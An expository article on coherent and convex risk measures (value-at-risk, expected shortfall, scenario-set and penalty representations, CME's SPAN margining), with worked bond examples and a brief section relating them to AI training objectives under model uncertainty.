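# Coherent and convex risk measures as a template for AI training objectives under model uncertainty

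## What is a risk measure, and why was value-at-risk criticised?

A risk measure is a rule that assigns one number to an uncertain loss. Banks, insurers and their regulators use risk measures to decide how much money a firm must hold in reserve, how large a position a trader may take, and which of two investments is safer. The best-known is value-at-risk (VaR), roughly the loss that a portfolio will exceed only on a rare bad day. Dissatisfaction with VaR led Artzner, Delbaen and colleagues to set out four properties that a sensible risk measure should have in *Coherent Measures of Risk* (1999), and a large mathematical theory grew from that paper. Researchers who train AI systems have since borrowed from the theory, because they too rely on models that may be wrong.

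### From an uncertain loss to one number

An engineer fixes the strength of a bridge before anyone knows which floods will come, and a fund manager buys shares before anyone knows what they will return. Rockafellar (2007), in *Coherent Approaches to Risk in Optimization Under Uncertainty*, uses cases like these to introduce the basic difficulty. Each decision leads to a list of possible costs, one for each way the future could turn out, and ranking two such lists requires a rule that reduces each to a single number.

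A random loss L gives the amount lost in each possible state of the world. Larger values of L are worse, and a negative value is a gain. A probability model P assigns a probability to each state. The model an analyst starts from is called the reference model, and it may be wrong. The expected value E[L] is the average of the possible losses, weighted by their probabilities under P. The 95% quantile of L is the smallest value x for which the loss is at most x with probability at least 95%.

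For many purposes, the expected value is a poor single-number summary of risk. Take a bond that loses 100 with probability 4% and nothing otherwise. Its expected loss is 4, but a firm that has set aside only 4 cannot cover the loss if the bond defaults. Setting aside the largest possible loss, 100, is safe, but a bank that did so for every loan would have little reason to lend. Rockafellar calls the expected value perhaps too "feeble" and the largest possible loss very conservative. Most practical risk measures fall between the two.

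In finance, a risk measure gives the amount of capital that a position requires. Capital is money that a firm's owners put at risk, and it absorbs losses before the firm's creditors suffer any. Föllmer and Weber (2015), in *The Axiomatic Approach to Risk Measures for Capital Determination*, start from a supervisor who decides which positions are acceptable. The risk of a position is the smallest amount of cash that its owner must add to make it acceptable. For example, a position with a risk of 30 needs at least 30 in added cash to be acceptable.

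### Bad luck and a bad model

All of this assumes that the probability measure P is known. In *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit* (1921), the economist Frank Knight reserved "risk" for cases where the distribution of outcomes is known, by calculation or from past statistics. He used "uncertainty" for cases where it is not, usually because the situation is too unusual to belong to any group of similar ones. Later writers call this second condition Knightian uncertainty or model uncertainty.

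Covering more bonds evens out chance variation in defaults, but it doesn't protect an insurer from a wrong default probability, because the error applies to every bond. Suppose an insurer covers 10,000 bonds that default independently, and it estimates that each has a 4% probability of default. If the estimate is right, about 400 will default, and the count will rarely differ from 400 by more than 40. If the true probability is 6%, about 600 will default.

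Knight weakened his own distinction between measurable and unmeasurable odds by conceding that it does not affect how a person acts in a single isolated decision. People turn their opinions into odds anyway, he wrote, and act on those. Someone who accepts this for all decisions needs only one probability model, however unreliable. The theory of risk measures also allows the opposite view, since, as Föllmer and Weber stress, its general form does not require anyone to choose one model in advance.

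### Value-at-risk and expected shortfall

VaR is a quantile of the loss. For a confidence level α, such as 95%,

$$\mathrm{VaR}_{\alpha}(L)=\min\{z : P(L\le z)\ge \alpha\}.$$

Value-at-risk (VaR) always comes with a time horizon. Glasserman (1999) explains in *Value at Risk (A)* that a portfolio with a one-day 95% VaR of 100 million dollars has only a 5% chance of losing more than that over the next day. A year has about 250 trading days, so a bank whose model is right should expect to lose more than its one-day 95% VaR on 12 or 13 of them.

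People often misread VaR as a worst case, and the early literature encouraged this mistake. J.P. Morgan's 1996 technical manual, which Glasserman quotes, called VaR a measure of the "maximum potential change in value" of a portfolio. Acerbi and Tasche (2001), in *Expected Shortfall*, describe the same number as the *minimum* loss in the worst 5% of cases. Their description is more useful because it shows that VaR is only the threshold at which the worst cases begin.

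They thought it strange that anyone would ask for the smallest of the bad losses when the natural question is how large those losses are on average. Expected shortfall (ES) answers that question. It is the average loss in the worst stated fraction of cases, and machine-learning papers usually call it conditional value-at-risk, or CVaR. One way to write it is as the average of VaR over all levels from α upwards:

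$$\mathrm{ES}_{\alpha}(L)=\frac{1}{1-\alpha}\int_{\alpha}^{1}\mathrm{VaR}_{\beta}(L)\,d\beta.$$

With a finite list of equally likely outcomes, the calculation needs only sorting and averaging. Suppose the six largest losses among 100 outcomes are 43, 20, 15, 12, 10 and 10. The 95% VaR is 10, and the 95% ES is the average of the five largest losses, which is 20. If the largest loss were 1,043 instead of 43, ES would rise to 220 and VaR would still be 10.

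In this example, ES counts only as many of the losses tied at 10 as it takes to fill the worst 5% of cases. Averaging all losses at or above VaR would instead include six outcomes, or 6% of cases, and give 18.3. The two methods agree when losses are spread smoothly. When losses come in lumps, as they do with defaults, *On the coherence of Expected Shortfall* (Acerbi and Tasche, 2002) shows that a careless definition of ES can lose the mathematical properties for which people choose it.

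### How VaR spread

By the 1980s each trading desk had its own measures of risk, such as sensitivity to the price of crude oil or to the yen. These could not be added together, so trading firms wanted a single number. Holton (2002) recounts in *History of Value-at-Risk* that the New York bank J.P. Morgan built a system to solve this in the late 1980s. Every day the trading units emailed in their exposures to several hundred market prices and rates, and the system combined them into one value-at-risk (VaR) figure for the whole firm. From 1990 that figure went into a report for the 4:15 PM treasury meeting, and from there to the chairman.

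Till Guldimann, one of the system's architects, had it demonstrated at a client conference in 1993, and several clients asked to buy or lease it. The bank did not sell software, so Guldimann proposed giving the method away. In October 1994, J.P. Morgan launched RiskMetrics, a free package consisting of a fifty-page technical document and a data set of volatilities and correlations for roughly twenty markets. By the time of *Return to RiskMetrics* (2001), the developers had distributed about 100,000 printed copies of the technical document across its editions.

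Holton does not think J.P. Morgan's RiskMetrics was a technical advance. In a 1993 survey of 80 derivatives dealers, 30% already used VaR to set limits on market risk. J.P. Morgan added publicity, and its timing was good. Orange County in California announced losses of 1.7 billion dollars in 1994, and early the next year a single trader in Singapore brought down the British bank Barings. Boards of directors wanted a number for risk, and RiskMetrics gave them a free way to get one. Banking supervisors soon allowed banks to use their own VaR figures in setting capital.

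RiskMetrics was a model, and VaR was a number it produced. The model assumed that market returns follow the normal distribution, or bell curve, and it estimated volatility from past returns, with more weight on recent days. Under those assumptions, the 95% VaR of a position is about 1.65 times the standard deviation of its profit and loss, ignoring any average gain. *Return to RiskMetrics* says that critics kept confusing the model with the number. VaR had problems from both its use of a quantile and the assumption of normal returns. The first kind remains whatever model is used, while the second would affect any risk measure computed under that assumption.

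### Two bonds

A small example shows the problem with the quantile. Two companies issue bonds. Each bond loses 100 with probability 4% and otherwise loses nothing, and the companies default independently. An investor can buy one bond, two bonds from the same company, or one from each.

| Position | Chance of any loss | Chance of losing 200 | Expected loss | 95% VaR | 99% VaR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
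| One bond | 4% | none | 4 | 0 | 100 |
| Two bonds, same company | 4% | 4% | 8 | 0 | 200 |
| One bond from each company | 7.84% | 0.16% | 8 | 100 | 100 |

A single bond is safe with probability 96%, which is more than 95%, so its 95% VaR is zero. The mixed pair avoids all loss only if both companies survive, which has probability 0.96 × 0.96, or 92.16%. The remaining 7.84% is more than 5%, so the pair's 95% VaR is 100, even though each bond on its own has a VaR of zero.

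The second and third rows show a worse problem, which is that a VaR limit can reward concentration. Both positions have the same expected loss, and the mixed pair is 25 times less likely to lose everything. Yet a trader with a VaR limit of 50 is allowed to hold two bonds from one company but not one from each.

A supervisor has a practical reason to object to value-at-risk. Acerbi and Tasche imagine a bank whose branches each hold enough capital for their own risk. To conclude that the whole bank holds enough, the supervisor needs a subadditive risk measure, meaning one under which the risk of a combined position is never more than the sum of the separate risks. If each branch holds one of the two bonds and uses value-at-risk, each sets aside nothing, and the bank as a whole is short by 100.

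Researchers dispute how often this happens outside textbooks. In the example, the anomaly disappears at the 99% level, where the pair requires 100 and the two bonds taken separately require 200. At the 95% level, it appears only if the default probability is between about 2.5% and 5%. Föllmer and Weber point out that, at any level of practical interest, VaR never penalises diversification when all the positions are jointly normal, so a bank that relied on the RiskMetrics assumptions would not have seen the problem in its own figures. *Subadditivity re–examined* uses theory and simulations to argue that VaR is subadditive in most practical applications, and that coherence alone is no reason to adopt anything more complicated. This defence is fair for portfolios of currencies and shares, but weaker for loans and bonds, where losses are rare but large.

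The defence also doesn't address the other half of the complaint, that VaR ignores the size of losses beyond the quantile. If the single bond were replaced with a contract that loses 10,000 with the same 4% probability, the 95% VaR would still be zero.

### When the model is wrong

Every figure in the table also depends on P and is sensitive to small changes in it. If the default probability rises from 4% to 6%, the 95% VaR of one bond jumps from 0 to 100. If the probability stays at 4% but the defaults are no longer independent, because the same recession always ruins both companies, the mixed pair loses 200 with probability 4%. This makes its worst outcome 25 times more likely, yet its 95% VaR falls from 100 to 0.

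Switching from VaR to ES would prevent the fall in that last case, because ES accounts for the size of the losses, but it would not show whether the defaults are independent. An analyst who computes ES under P alone still has to trust P for the probabilities of rare events, where past data are scarcest. The developers of RiskMetrics reached a similar view from experience. By 2001 they wrote that a single risk statistic from a single model was inadequate, and they recommended adding other measures and stress tests.

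### The same difficulty in training an AI system

Designers of AI systems face a similar problem. A policy is the rule by which an AI system chooses its outputs or actions, and a language model is one example. A reward is a number that scores an output or action, with larger numbers being better, and a loss is the reward with its sign reversed. A training objective is the quantity that the training procedure tries to raise or lower by adjusting the policy, and a common choice is the expected reward. That expectation relies on a collection of situations to model those the system will meet in use, and often on a reward model, which is a learned scorer that stands in for human judgement. A policy can earn a high average reward and still do great harm in a few cases, and the average itself can be wrong if the scorer is wrong. Optimising an average also tends to produce extreme solutions. When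 Rockafellar minimised the expected loss of a portfolio of four stocks, the solution put all the money into a single risky stock.

The resemblance between capital requirements and training objectives is limited, because capital absorbs a portfolio's losses, whereas a training objective shapes the policy that causes them. A rule designed to set capital may therefore not work as a training objective. It would have to guard against errors in the model as well as bad outcomes that the model allows for, and someone would have to choose which alternative models to consider and how much weight to give them. It would also have to keep measuring risk accurately once a training procedure starts searching for policies that score well on it. Banks have faced each of these difficulties since the 1990s, with traders in place of the training procedure, and they learned partly from the losses of 2008. It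 is unclear whether their experience gives designers of AI systems a usable method or mainly a list of mistakes to avoid.

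## Why is every coherent risk measure a worst case over a set of probabilities?

Artzner and colleagues call a risk measure coherent when it satisfies four axioms. Write ρ(L) for the capital that a position with loss L requires, with all amounts in today's money so that interest plays no part. For all losses L and M, the axioms are:

- monotonicity: if L ≤ M in every state of the world, then ρ(L) ≤ ρ(M);
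- cash additivity: ρ(L + c) = ρ(L) + c for every fixed amount c;
- positive homogeneity: ρ(kL) = kρ(L) for every number k ≥ 0;
- subadditivity: ρ(L + M) ≤ ρ(L) + ρ(M).

A common rule of thumb, which sets capital equal to the expected loss plus one standard deviation, violates monotonicity. A free lottery ticket that pays 100 with probability 1% has an expected loss of −1 and a standard deviation of about 10. Under this rule, its owner would have to set aside about 9, even though the ticket cannot lose money.

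Cash additivity makes ρ(L) an amount of money. If the owner of a position adds exactly ρ(L) in cash, the loss becomes L − ρ(L), which has zero risk. Positive homogeneity means that twice the position needs twice the capital, and that switching from dollars to cents changes only the units. This axiom is the most disputed, because a very large holding may be hard to sell.

Acerbi and Tasche imagine a supervisor who needs subadditivity to add up the capital of separate branches. Without it, a trader who owes a deposit on one account could sometimes reduce the deposit by splitting the account in two. Value-at-risk (VaR) satisfies the other three axioms but not subadditivity.

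### From acceptable positions to probabilities

Instead of assigning each position a number, a supervisor could decide which positions need no extra capital. These positions, the ones with ρ(L) ≤ 0, form the acceptance set. The set determines ρ(L), which is the smallest amount of cash that brings the position into the set. *Coherent Risk Measures on General Probability Spaces* (Delbaen, 2000) shows that coherent risk measures correspond one to one with acceptance sets of a certain shape. Such a set contains every position that never loses money. If it contains L, it contains every positive multiple of L, and if it contains L and M, it contains L + M. A set with these last two properties is a convex cone.

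Suppose there are only two states, recession and no recession. The supervisor lets a firm risk losing 3 in a recession to gain 1 otherwise, or risk losing 1 outside a recession to gain 9 in one, but accepts no worse odds in either case. The first bet breaks even on average if the probability of a recession is 25%, and the second if it is 10%. A position is then acceptable exactly when its expected loss is zero or less at both probabilities, and hence at every probability in between. The accepted odds therefore define a range of recession probabilities, from 10% to 25%, even though the supervisor never specified any.

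The range also gives the capital for any other position. A loan that loses 100 in a recession needs 25, its expected loss when the probability of recession is 25%. An asset that loses 100 outside a recession needs 90, its expected loss when that probability is 10%. A firm that holds both always loses 100, so it needs 100, less than the 115 that the two require separately.

The representation theorem extends this to any finite number of states. A risk measure is coherent if and only if there is a set 𝒬 of probability models, the scenario set, such that

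$$\rho(L)=\max_{Q\in\mathcal{Q}} E_Q[L],$$

where E_Q[L] is the expected loss under the model Q. That every such maximum is coherent takes only a few lines to check. For subadditivity, take the model that is worst for L + M. Under that model the expected loss on L is at most ρ(L), the expected loss on M is at most ρ(M), and the two add up to ρ(L + M).

The converse needs some geometry. With n states, a loss is a list of n numbers, or a point in n-dimensional space, and the acceptance set A is a convex cone in that space. The cone is closed, meaning that it includes its boundary, because monotonicity and cash additivity prevent ρ from jumping: a change of at most ε in every state changes ρ by at most ε. Now fix a loss L and choose any number m below ρ(L). The position L − m has risk ρ(L) − m, which is positive, so it lies outside A. A flat surface through the origin, called a hyperplane, separates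 any point outside a closed convex cone from the cone. In terms of numbers, there are weights q₁, …, qₙ, not all zero, with

$$\sum_i q_i M_i \le 0 \ \text{ for every } M \text{ in } A, \qquad \sum_i q_i\,(L_i-m) > 0.$$

These weights can be rescaled into a probability model Q. A position that gains 1 in state i and nothing elsewhere never loses money, so it belongs to A. Substituting it into the first inequality gives −qᵢ ≤ 0, so no weight is negative. Dividing the weights by their sum makes them add up to 1, and the second inequality becomes E_Q[L] > m.

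Let the scenario set consist of all models under which no acceptable position has a positive expected loss. The model Q belongs to this set. The position L − ρ(L) has zero risk, so it is acceptable, and the expected value of L is therefore at most ρ(L) under every model in the set. For each m below ρ(L), the set also contains a model under which the expected value of L is above m. Because the set is closed and bounded, the expected value of L equals ρ(L) under one of its models, so ρ(L) is the worst-case expected loss over the set.

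The "probabilities" are weights that are never negative and add up to 1, and they follow from the axioms whether or not anyone thinks them plausible. The theorem allows any scenario set. A set containing only the reference model P gives the ordinary expected loss, while a set containing every possible model gives the largest possible loss.

### Older versions of the theorem

Statisticians and economists knew much of this mathematics before anyone applied it to bank capital. Peter Huber, a founder of robust statistics, had studied the same maximum under the name "upper expectation". In Peter Walley's theory of imprecise probabilities, a person may set a higher price for selling a gamble than for buying it. Someone whose probability for a recession ranges from 10% to 25% would pay up to 10 for a ticket worth 100 in a recession, and would sell it for no less than 25. Delbaen refers readers to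 Walley's work and considers it relevant to risk management.

The closest related work is in economics, where *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior* (Gilboa and Schmeidler, 1986) starts from Daniel Ellsberg's 1961 thought experiment. Two urns each hold 100 balls, all red or black. Urn A holds 50 of each colour, and the mix in urn B is unknown. Correctly guessing the colour of a ball drawn from either urn wins 100 dollars. People tend to be indifferent between red and black within each urn, but they would rather bet on urn A. No single probability model fits these choices. Someone who would rather bet on black from urn A must think black is less than 50% likely in urn B, and the same goes for red, but the two probabilities for urn B must add up to 100%.

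Gilboa and Schmeidler suggest that people know too little about urn B to settle on one probability, so they consider a set of probabilities and judge each bet by its lowest expected utility over that set. Someone who thinks urn B holds between 40 and 60 black balls gives either bet on it a worst-case winning chance of 40%, below the 50% for urn A. The worst case is a minimum here because higher utility is better. If we define loss as negative utility, the same rule judges each bet by its highest expected loss, which is a coherent risk measure.

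Gilboa and Schmeidler derive this rule from axioms about preferences, two of which are distinctive. Uncertainty aversion means that a person who is indifferent between two bets likes a random mixture of them at least as much as either one. For example, tossing a fair coin to choose between red and black gives an even chance of winning from urn B, whatever its contents. Certainty independence means that mixing two bets with the same sure prize never reverses the preference between them. In the proof, certainty independence leads to counterparts of cash additivity and positive homogeneity, uncertainty aversion leads to the counterpart of subadditivity, and a separating hyperplane again produces the probabilities. The journal version appeared in 1989, ten years before *Coherent Measures of Risk*. They traced the idea to earlier statisticians, including Abraham Wald, who in 1950 recommended minimising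 the worst-case loss when no prior distribution is available.

Three fields arrived at the worst-case rule from nearly the same assumptions, so their agreement is weaker support for it than it may seem. The hyperplane argument works wherever those assumptions hold. Anyone who doubts the rule has to reject one of the axioms, and the agreement does not show that the axioms are right.

### Infinitely many outcomes

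The proof above covers only finitely many states, but share prices and interest rates can take infinitely many values. Delbaen extended the theorem to bounded losses on general probability spaces. The hyperplane argument still works there, but the weights it produces may be only finitely additive. The weights of finitely many disjoint events then sum to the weight of their union, but this can fail for infinitely many events. For example, if the states are the whole numbers 1, 2, 3, ..., such a weighting can give 1 to the whole set and 0 to every single number.

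Under a risk measure built on that weighting, a position that loses 1 in each of the first n states and nothing in the rest has zero risk, however large n is. As n grows, the position approaches a certain loss of 1, which has a risk of 1, so the capital requirement jumps from 0 to 1 in the limit. Delbaen rules this out with the Fatou property, which requires that if a bounded sequence of losses converges to L, then ρ(L) does not exceed the lower limit of the risks along the sequence. He proves that a coherent risk measure has this property exactly when ordinary probability models suffice to represent it. Even then, there may be no single worst model, only models that come arbitrarily close to the worst case. For a risk measure defined on all continuous functions of the outcome, *Monetary Utility Functions on C_b(X) Spaces* (2022) shows that the Fatou property follows from the other assumptions.

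Delbaen observes that a regulator, a bank and the bank's departments may all hold different views of the probabilities. This version of the theorem requires them to agree only on which events are possible, and the reference model P serves only to specify those events. The requirement is weak, but every model in the scenario set must assign probability zero to any event that has probability zero under P, so if P wrongly rules out an event, no scenario corrects the error.

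Delbaen also found that if P allows a continuous range of outcomes, no coherent risk measure is finite for every random loss, however extreme. VaR is finite for every loss and satisfies the other three axioms, so at any confidence level it must violate subadditivity for some pair of positions. Delbaen therefore lets the risk of a position be infinite, which means that no amount of capital makes it acceptable. He excludes a risk of minus infinity because it would let a firm withdraw unlimited capital.

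### Sixteen scenarios in Chicago

Futures exchanges were using a maximum over scenarios a decade before the axioms. The Chicago Mercantile Exchange developed SPAN (Standard Portfolio Analysis of Risk) in 1988 to set margin, the deposit a trader leaves with the exchange as security against losses. According to CME Group's *SPAN methodology*, more than 50 exchanges and clearing organisations have adopted it.

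SPAN calculates a portfolio's gain or loss in 16 scenarios. Fourteen of them combine a rise or fall in volatility with a price that either stays the same or moves up or down by one third, two thirds or all of the "price scan range". CME Group's *CME SPAN Methodology Overview* defines this range, which each exchange chooses, as the largest price movement reasonably likely to occur. In the remaining two scenarios, described in CME Group's *Risk Arrays*, the price moves up or down by three times the range, and SPAN counts only 30% of the loss. The core of the margin requirement is the largest of the 16 resulting losses.

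This maximum fits the representation theorem. Each of the 14 ordinary scenarios is a probability model that puts all its weight on one state, so its expected loss is the loss in that state. Each extreme scenario gives 30% probability to the extreme move and 70% to a state in which nothing changes. SPAN therefore takes the largest of 16 expected losses. Artzner and colleagues examined SPAN in their 1999 paper and presented scenario-based methods as the universal way to construct coherent measures.

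The extreme scenarios never determine the margin for a plain futures contract. If a fall by the full scan range costs the trader 3,000 dollars, a fall three times as large costs 9,000, but only 30% of that, or 2,700, counts toward the margin. The extreme scenarios matter for people who sell options, because their losses can grow much faster than the price move. An option that costs its seller nothing within the scan range and 20,000 dollars in the extreme scenario needs 6,000 dollars of margin.

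A coherent risk measure can still miss a risk that its scenarios leave out. CME Group explains in *SPAN Generates 16 Risk Scenarios, Shocking Price and Volatility, to Determine Margins* that an option which pays out only after a very large price move may show little or no risk to its seller in any of the 16 scenarios, so the exchange charges a minimum amount on such options. The successor system relies less on listed scenarios. The formula in CME Group's *SPAN 2 Methodology and Functionality* takes a weighted average of a stress loss and a historical VaR, the measure whose faults prompted the coherence axioms, and adds charges for illiquid and concentrated positions.

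### The scenarios behind expected shortfall

Expected shortfall (ES) doesn't look like a maximum over probability models, but it is one. At confidence level α, the tail fraction is 1 − α, so a 95% ES has a tail fraction of 5%. Its scenario set contains every model that makes no event more than 1/(1 − α) times as likely as P does:

$$\mathrm{ES}_{\alpha}(L)=\max\Big\{E_Q[L] : \frac{dQ}{dP}\le \frac{1}{1-\alpha}\Big\}.$$

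dQ/dP is the density of Q with respect to P. With finitely many states, it is each state's probability under Q divided by its probability under P. A 95% ES caps this ratio at 20.

In the worst model in the set, the state with the largest loss has 20 times its probability under P. The same is true of the state with the next-largest loss, and so on until the probabilities add up to 1. No other model in the set has a larger expected loss, because moving probability from a larger loss to a smaller one lowers the expected loss. The states included have a total probability of 5% under P, since 20 times 5% is 1. If including all of the last state would exceed 5%, only part of it counts. The expected loss is therefore the average loss over the worst 5% of cases, which is the definition of ES. In the earlier example with 100 equally likely outcomes, the probability of each of the five largest losses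 rises from 1% to 20%, and the expected loss is 20, as before.

The two bonds from the earlier example, with their independent 4% default probabilities, show how this works when losses come in lumps.

| Position | 95% VaR | 95% ES | Worst model in the scenario set |
|---|---|---|---|
| One bond | 0 | 80 | default 80% |
| Two bonds, same company | 0 | 160 | default 80% |
| One bond from each company | 100 | 103.2 | both default 3.2%, exactly one defaults 96.8% |

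For a single bond, the cap allows the default probability to rise from 4% to 80%, so the expected loss is 80, or 160 for two bonds from one company. For the mixed pair, the worst state is that both companies default, and its probability can rise only from 0.16% to 3.2%. The remaining 96.8% goes to the states with exactly one default, so the expected loss is 3.2% of 200 plus 96.8% of 100, or 103.2. The mixed pair is therefore less risky than two bonds from one company under ES, which reverses the VaR ranking.

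The pair needs less than the sum of 160 because a single model has to apply to both bonds at once. If each company defaulted with probability 80%, both would default together at least 60% of the time, but the cap allows only 3.2%. In the worst model for the pair, each company defaults with probability 51.6%. If the same recession always ruined both companies, the pair would need the full 160.

The cap of 20 also limits the size of the errors in P that ES can protect against. An event with a probability of one in a million under P has a probability of at most 20 in a million under any model in the set. A firm that wants to guard against larger errors has to raise the confidence level, but this also makes ES concentrate on a smaller part of the tail, because the confidence level sets both the cap and the part of the tail that ES measures.

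### Careful definitions and a useful formula

The shortcut of averaging all losses at or above VaR, which Acerbi and Tasche call the tail conditional expectation, fails badly on these bonds. One bond has a 95% VaR of zero, so the shortcut averages over every outcome and gives 4. It gives about 102 for the mixed pair, even though the separate values for the two bonds add up to only 8. Acerbi and Tasche show the same failure with two bonds whose defaults never coincide.

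Artzner and colleagues had proposed a coherent alternative, the worst conditional expectation, which is the largest average loss over any event with a probability above 5%. Acerbi and Tasche point out that its value can depend on details of the model that have nothing to do with the position. In a model that contains a single bond and only the states "default" and "no default", the worst conditional expectation is 4, because default is too unlikely to count as one of these events. Adding the second company to the model divides the states more finely, so more events qualify, and the figure for the same bond rises to about 51, while ES is 80 in both models.

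Acerbi and Tasche recommend a definition of ES that depends only on the distribution of the loss, and they prove that it is subadditive whether or not that distribution has jumps. ES also changes gradually with the confidence level. When the level rises from 95.9% to 96.1%, the VaR of one bond jumps from 0 to 100, while its ES rises from about 98 to 100. Föllmer and Weber add a reason to choose ES over other coherent measures. If the probability model is rich enough, ES is the smallest coherent measure that depends only on the distribution of losses under P and never falls below VaR.

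Sorting outcomes is a clumsy way to calculate ES when the outcomes change with every decision. Rockafellar and Uryasev (2002), in *Conditional value-at-risk for general loss distributions*, use a formula that avoids it:

$$\mathrm{ES}_{\alpha}(L)=\min_{z}\Big\{z+\frac{1}{1-\alpha}\,E\big[(L-z)^{+}\big]\Big\}.$$

Here (L − z)⁺ is the amount by which the loss exceeds z, or zero if it does not. If z is a cash reserve, each unit of reserve costs 1, and at the 95% level each unit of expected loss beyond the reserve costs 20. ES is the lowest total cost, and VaR is a reserve that achieves it. For the mixed pair of bonds, the expected loss is 8, so a reserve of zero has a total cost of 20 × 8 = 160. The loss exceeds a reserve of 100 only if both bonds default, which makes the expected loss beyond the reserve 0.16 and the total cost 100 + 20 × 0.16 = 103.2.

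The formula follows from the scenario set in one line. For any reserve z and any model Q in the set,

$$E_Q[L]\;\le\; z+E_Q\big[(L-z)^{+}\big]\;\le\; z+\frac{1}{1-\alpha}\,E\big[(L-z)^{+}\big].$$

The first inequality holds because L is never more than z plus the excess over z, and the second holds because the density is capped. Both become equalities when z is the VaR and Q is the worst model, since that model assigns zero density to losses below the VaR and the maximum density to losses above it.

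Because ES is now written as a minimum, an investor can find the portfolio with the lowest ES by searching over portfolios and reserves at the same time. Rockafellar and Uryasev stress in *Optimization of conditional value-at-risk* that this search also yields the VaR. If losses are proportional to the amounts held and the model is a finite list of scenarios, the search is a linear programme, which computers can solve quickly even at large scale. It needs one extra variable per scenario for the excess loss. In their 2002 paper, Rockafellar and Uryasev applied the method to index tracking, which means building a portfolio that follows a market index.

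## What changes when unlikely models are penalised instead of excluded?

A large holding is harder to sell than a small one. Scandolo and Acerbi (2011), in *Liquidity and coherent risk measures*, report the cost of selling a portfolio of 36 US shares at once, using the buy and sell orders on the market that day. The sale would have cost 0.2% of the portfolio's value at 1 million dollars, 1.74% at 10 million, 11.23% at 100 million and 14.78% at 1 billion. In dollars, selling the 10 million portfolio would therefore have cost about 87 times as much as selling the 1 million one.

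Positive homogeneity rules this out, since under that axiom a position ten times as large needs exactly ten times the capital. It also means that any multiple of an acceptable position is acceptable, however large, which Föllmer and Weber find questionable from a financial point of view. Föllmer and Schied (2002), in *Convex measures of risk and trading constraints*, used the liquidity argument to replace positive homogeneity and subadditivity with a single weaker axiom, convexity:

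$$\rho(\lambda L+(1-\lambda)M)\;\le\;\lambda\rho(L)+(1-\lambda)\rho(M)\quad\text{for } 0\le\lambda\le 1.$$

Convexity means that a blend of two positions is never riskier than the weighted average of their risks. A convex risk measure satisfies this axiom together with monotonicity and cash additivity, and here it also assigns zero risk to holding nothing. Frittelli and Rosazza Gianin arrived at the same class independently in *Putting order in risk measures* (2002), as did David Heath, who had developed the original coherence axioms with three others. According to *Convex Risk Measures* (Föllmer and Knispel), actuaries had already used such rules, with the sign reversed, to set insurance premiums.

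*Elicitability and its Application in Risk Management* (2017) shows that convexity alone makes risk grow at least in proportion to the size of a position. For k ≥ 1, the position L is a weighted average of kL, with weight 1/k, and the zero position, so convexity gives ρ(L) ≤ ρ(kL)/k, and therefore ρ(kL) ≥ kρ(L).

A convex risk measure that is not positively homogeneous cannot be subadditive either. If it were subadditive, ρ(2L) would have to equal 2ρ(L), and the same reasoning extends to every multiple, so the measure would be coherent. Without subadditivity, a supervisor can no longer be sure that a bank is safe if each of its branches is.

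### Is liquidity a good reason?

Acerbi and Scandolo think illiquidity should be accounted for in the portfolio's value rather than by changing the axioms. In *Liquidity risk theory and coherent measures of risk* (2008), they distinguish a portfolio from its value. In an illiquid market, doubling the number of shares does not double what they would sell for. If the loss L is calculated from realistic sale prices, a coherent risk measure applied to L can more than double when the portfolio doubles. In their 2011 slides, they add that convex risk measures have had almost no impact in practice, partly because nobody can explain in plain words what the numbers mean.

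Lacker (2015), in *Liquidity, risk measures, and concentration of measure*, defends the convex approach against Acerbi and Scandolo's objection that a convex measure does not become coherent again as liquidity risk vanishes. Lacker replies that it does, because the risk per unit, ρ(kL)/k, approaches a coherent risk measure as k shrinks to zero. This answers the objection about small positions, but Acerbi and Scandolo still have the stronger argument about liquidity. A convex measure depends only on the loss L, so if two assets have the same losses in every state, it assigns the same risk to equally large holdings of each, even if one is far easier to sell.

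Limits on hedging are a separate reason to use convex measures. Suppose a supervisor applies a coherent rule that requires capital equal to a firm's largest possible loss, and lets the firm reduce that loss by buying insurance. A bond can lose 100, and one insurance contract costs 5 and pays 100 if the bond defaults. A firm with one bond and one contract needs capital of 5. If only one contract is available, a firm with two bonds from the same company needs 105. Föllmer and Schied introduced convex measures partly because such limits turn a coherent measure into one that is convex but not coherent.

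### The penalty function

The representation theorem survives the change, with one extra term. With finitely many states, a risk measure is convex if and only if

$$\rho(L)=\sup_{Q}\{E_Q[L]-\alpha(Q)\},$$

where Q ranges over all probability models and α(Q) is a penalty, in money, for using Q. (This α is unrelated to the confidence level of VaR and ES.) A penalty of zero gives a model full credence, and an infinite penalty excludes it.

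The supervisor in the earlier example accepts recession probabilities from 10% to 25%, but a colleague fears that the true figure is 40%. A coherent measure can either exclude the 40% model, so that a loan losing 100 in a recession needs capital of 25, or include it without penalty, so that the loan needs 40. A convex measure can instead include the 40% model with a penalty of 20. One loan still needs 25, because 40 − 20 is only 20. Two loans need 60, because 80 − 20 exceeds the 50 required at a probability of 25%. Ten loans need 380 instead of 250. The penalty is a fixed sum, so an unlikely model affects the capital requirement only when enough money is at stake.

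The proof reuses the hyperplane argument from the coherent case. The acceptance set A is still closed and convex, but it need not be a cone, so the hyperplane that separates it from an unacceptable position need not pass through the origin. The weights of the hyperplane give the model Q, as before, and its offset from the origin gives the penalty:

$$\alpha(Q)=\sup_{M\in A}E_Q[M].$$

The penalty α(Q) is the largest expected loss that any acceptable position has under Q. Since L − ρ(L) is acceptable, E_Q[L] − ρ(L) ≤ α(Q) for every Q, so ρ(L) is at least sup_Q (E_Q[L] − α(Q)). For any m below ρ(L), the position L − m is unacceptable, and a separating hyperplane gives a model Q with E_Q[L] − m > α(Q). The supremum therefore exceeds every such m, so it equals ρ(L).

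By the same formula, a coherent measure allows only two penalties, zero and infinity. Its acceptance set A is a cone, so if some acceptable M has a positive expected loss under Q, every positive multiple of M is also acceptable and α(Q) is infinite. If no acceptable position has a positive expected loss under Q, then α(Q) is zero, because the zero position is acceptable and has zero expected loss. The models with zero penalty form the scenario set.

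### Relative entropy and the entropic risk measure

In principle someone could choose a penalty for every model separately. In practice analysts usually start from a reference model P and let the penalty grow with the distance from it. The most common measure of distance is relative entropy, also known as the Kullback–Leibler or KL divergence:

$$H(Q|P)=E_Q\Big[\log\frac{dQ}{dP}\Big]=\sum_i q_i\log\frac{q_i}{p_i}.$$

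The sum applies when there are finitely many states, and the logarithm is natural. Relative entropy is zero when Q equals P and positive otherwise. It is infinite if Q gives a positive probability to an event that has zero probability under P. For a bond with a 4% default probability under P, a model with 6% has a relative entropy of 0.0045, one with 50% has 0.94, and one in which default is certain has 3.2. Relative entropy measures the average evidence against P, on a logarithmic scale, from one outcome drawn from Q, so a model with a small relative entropy is hard to tell apart from P using data.

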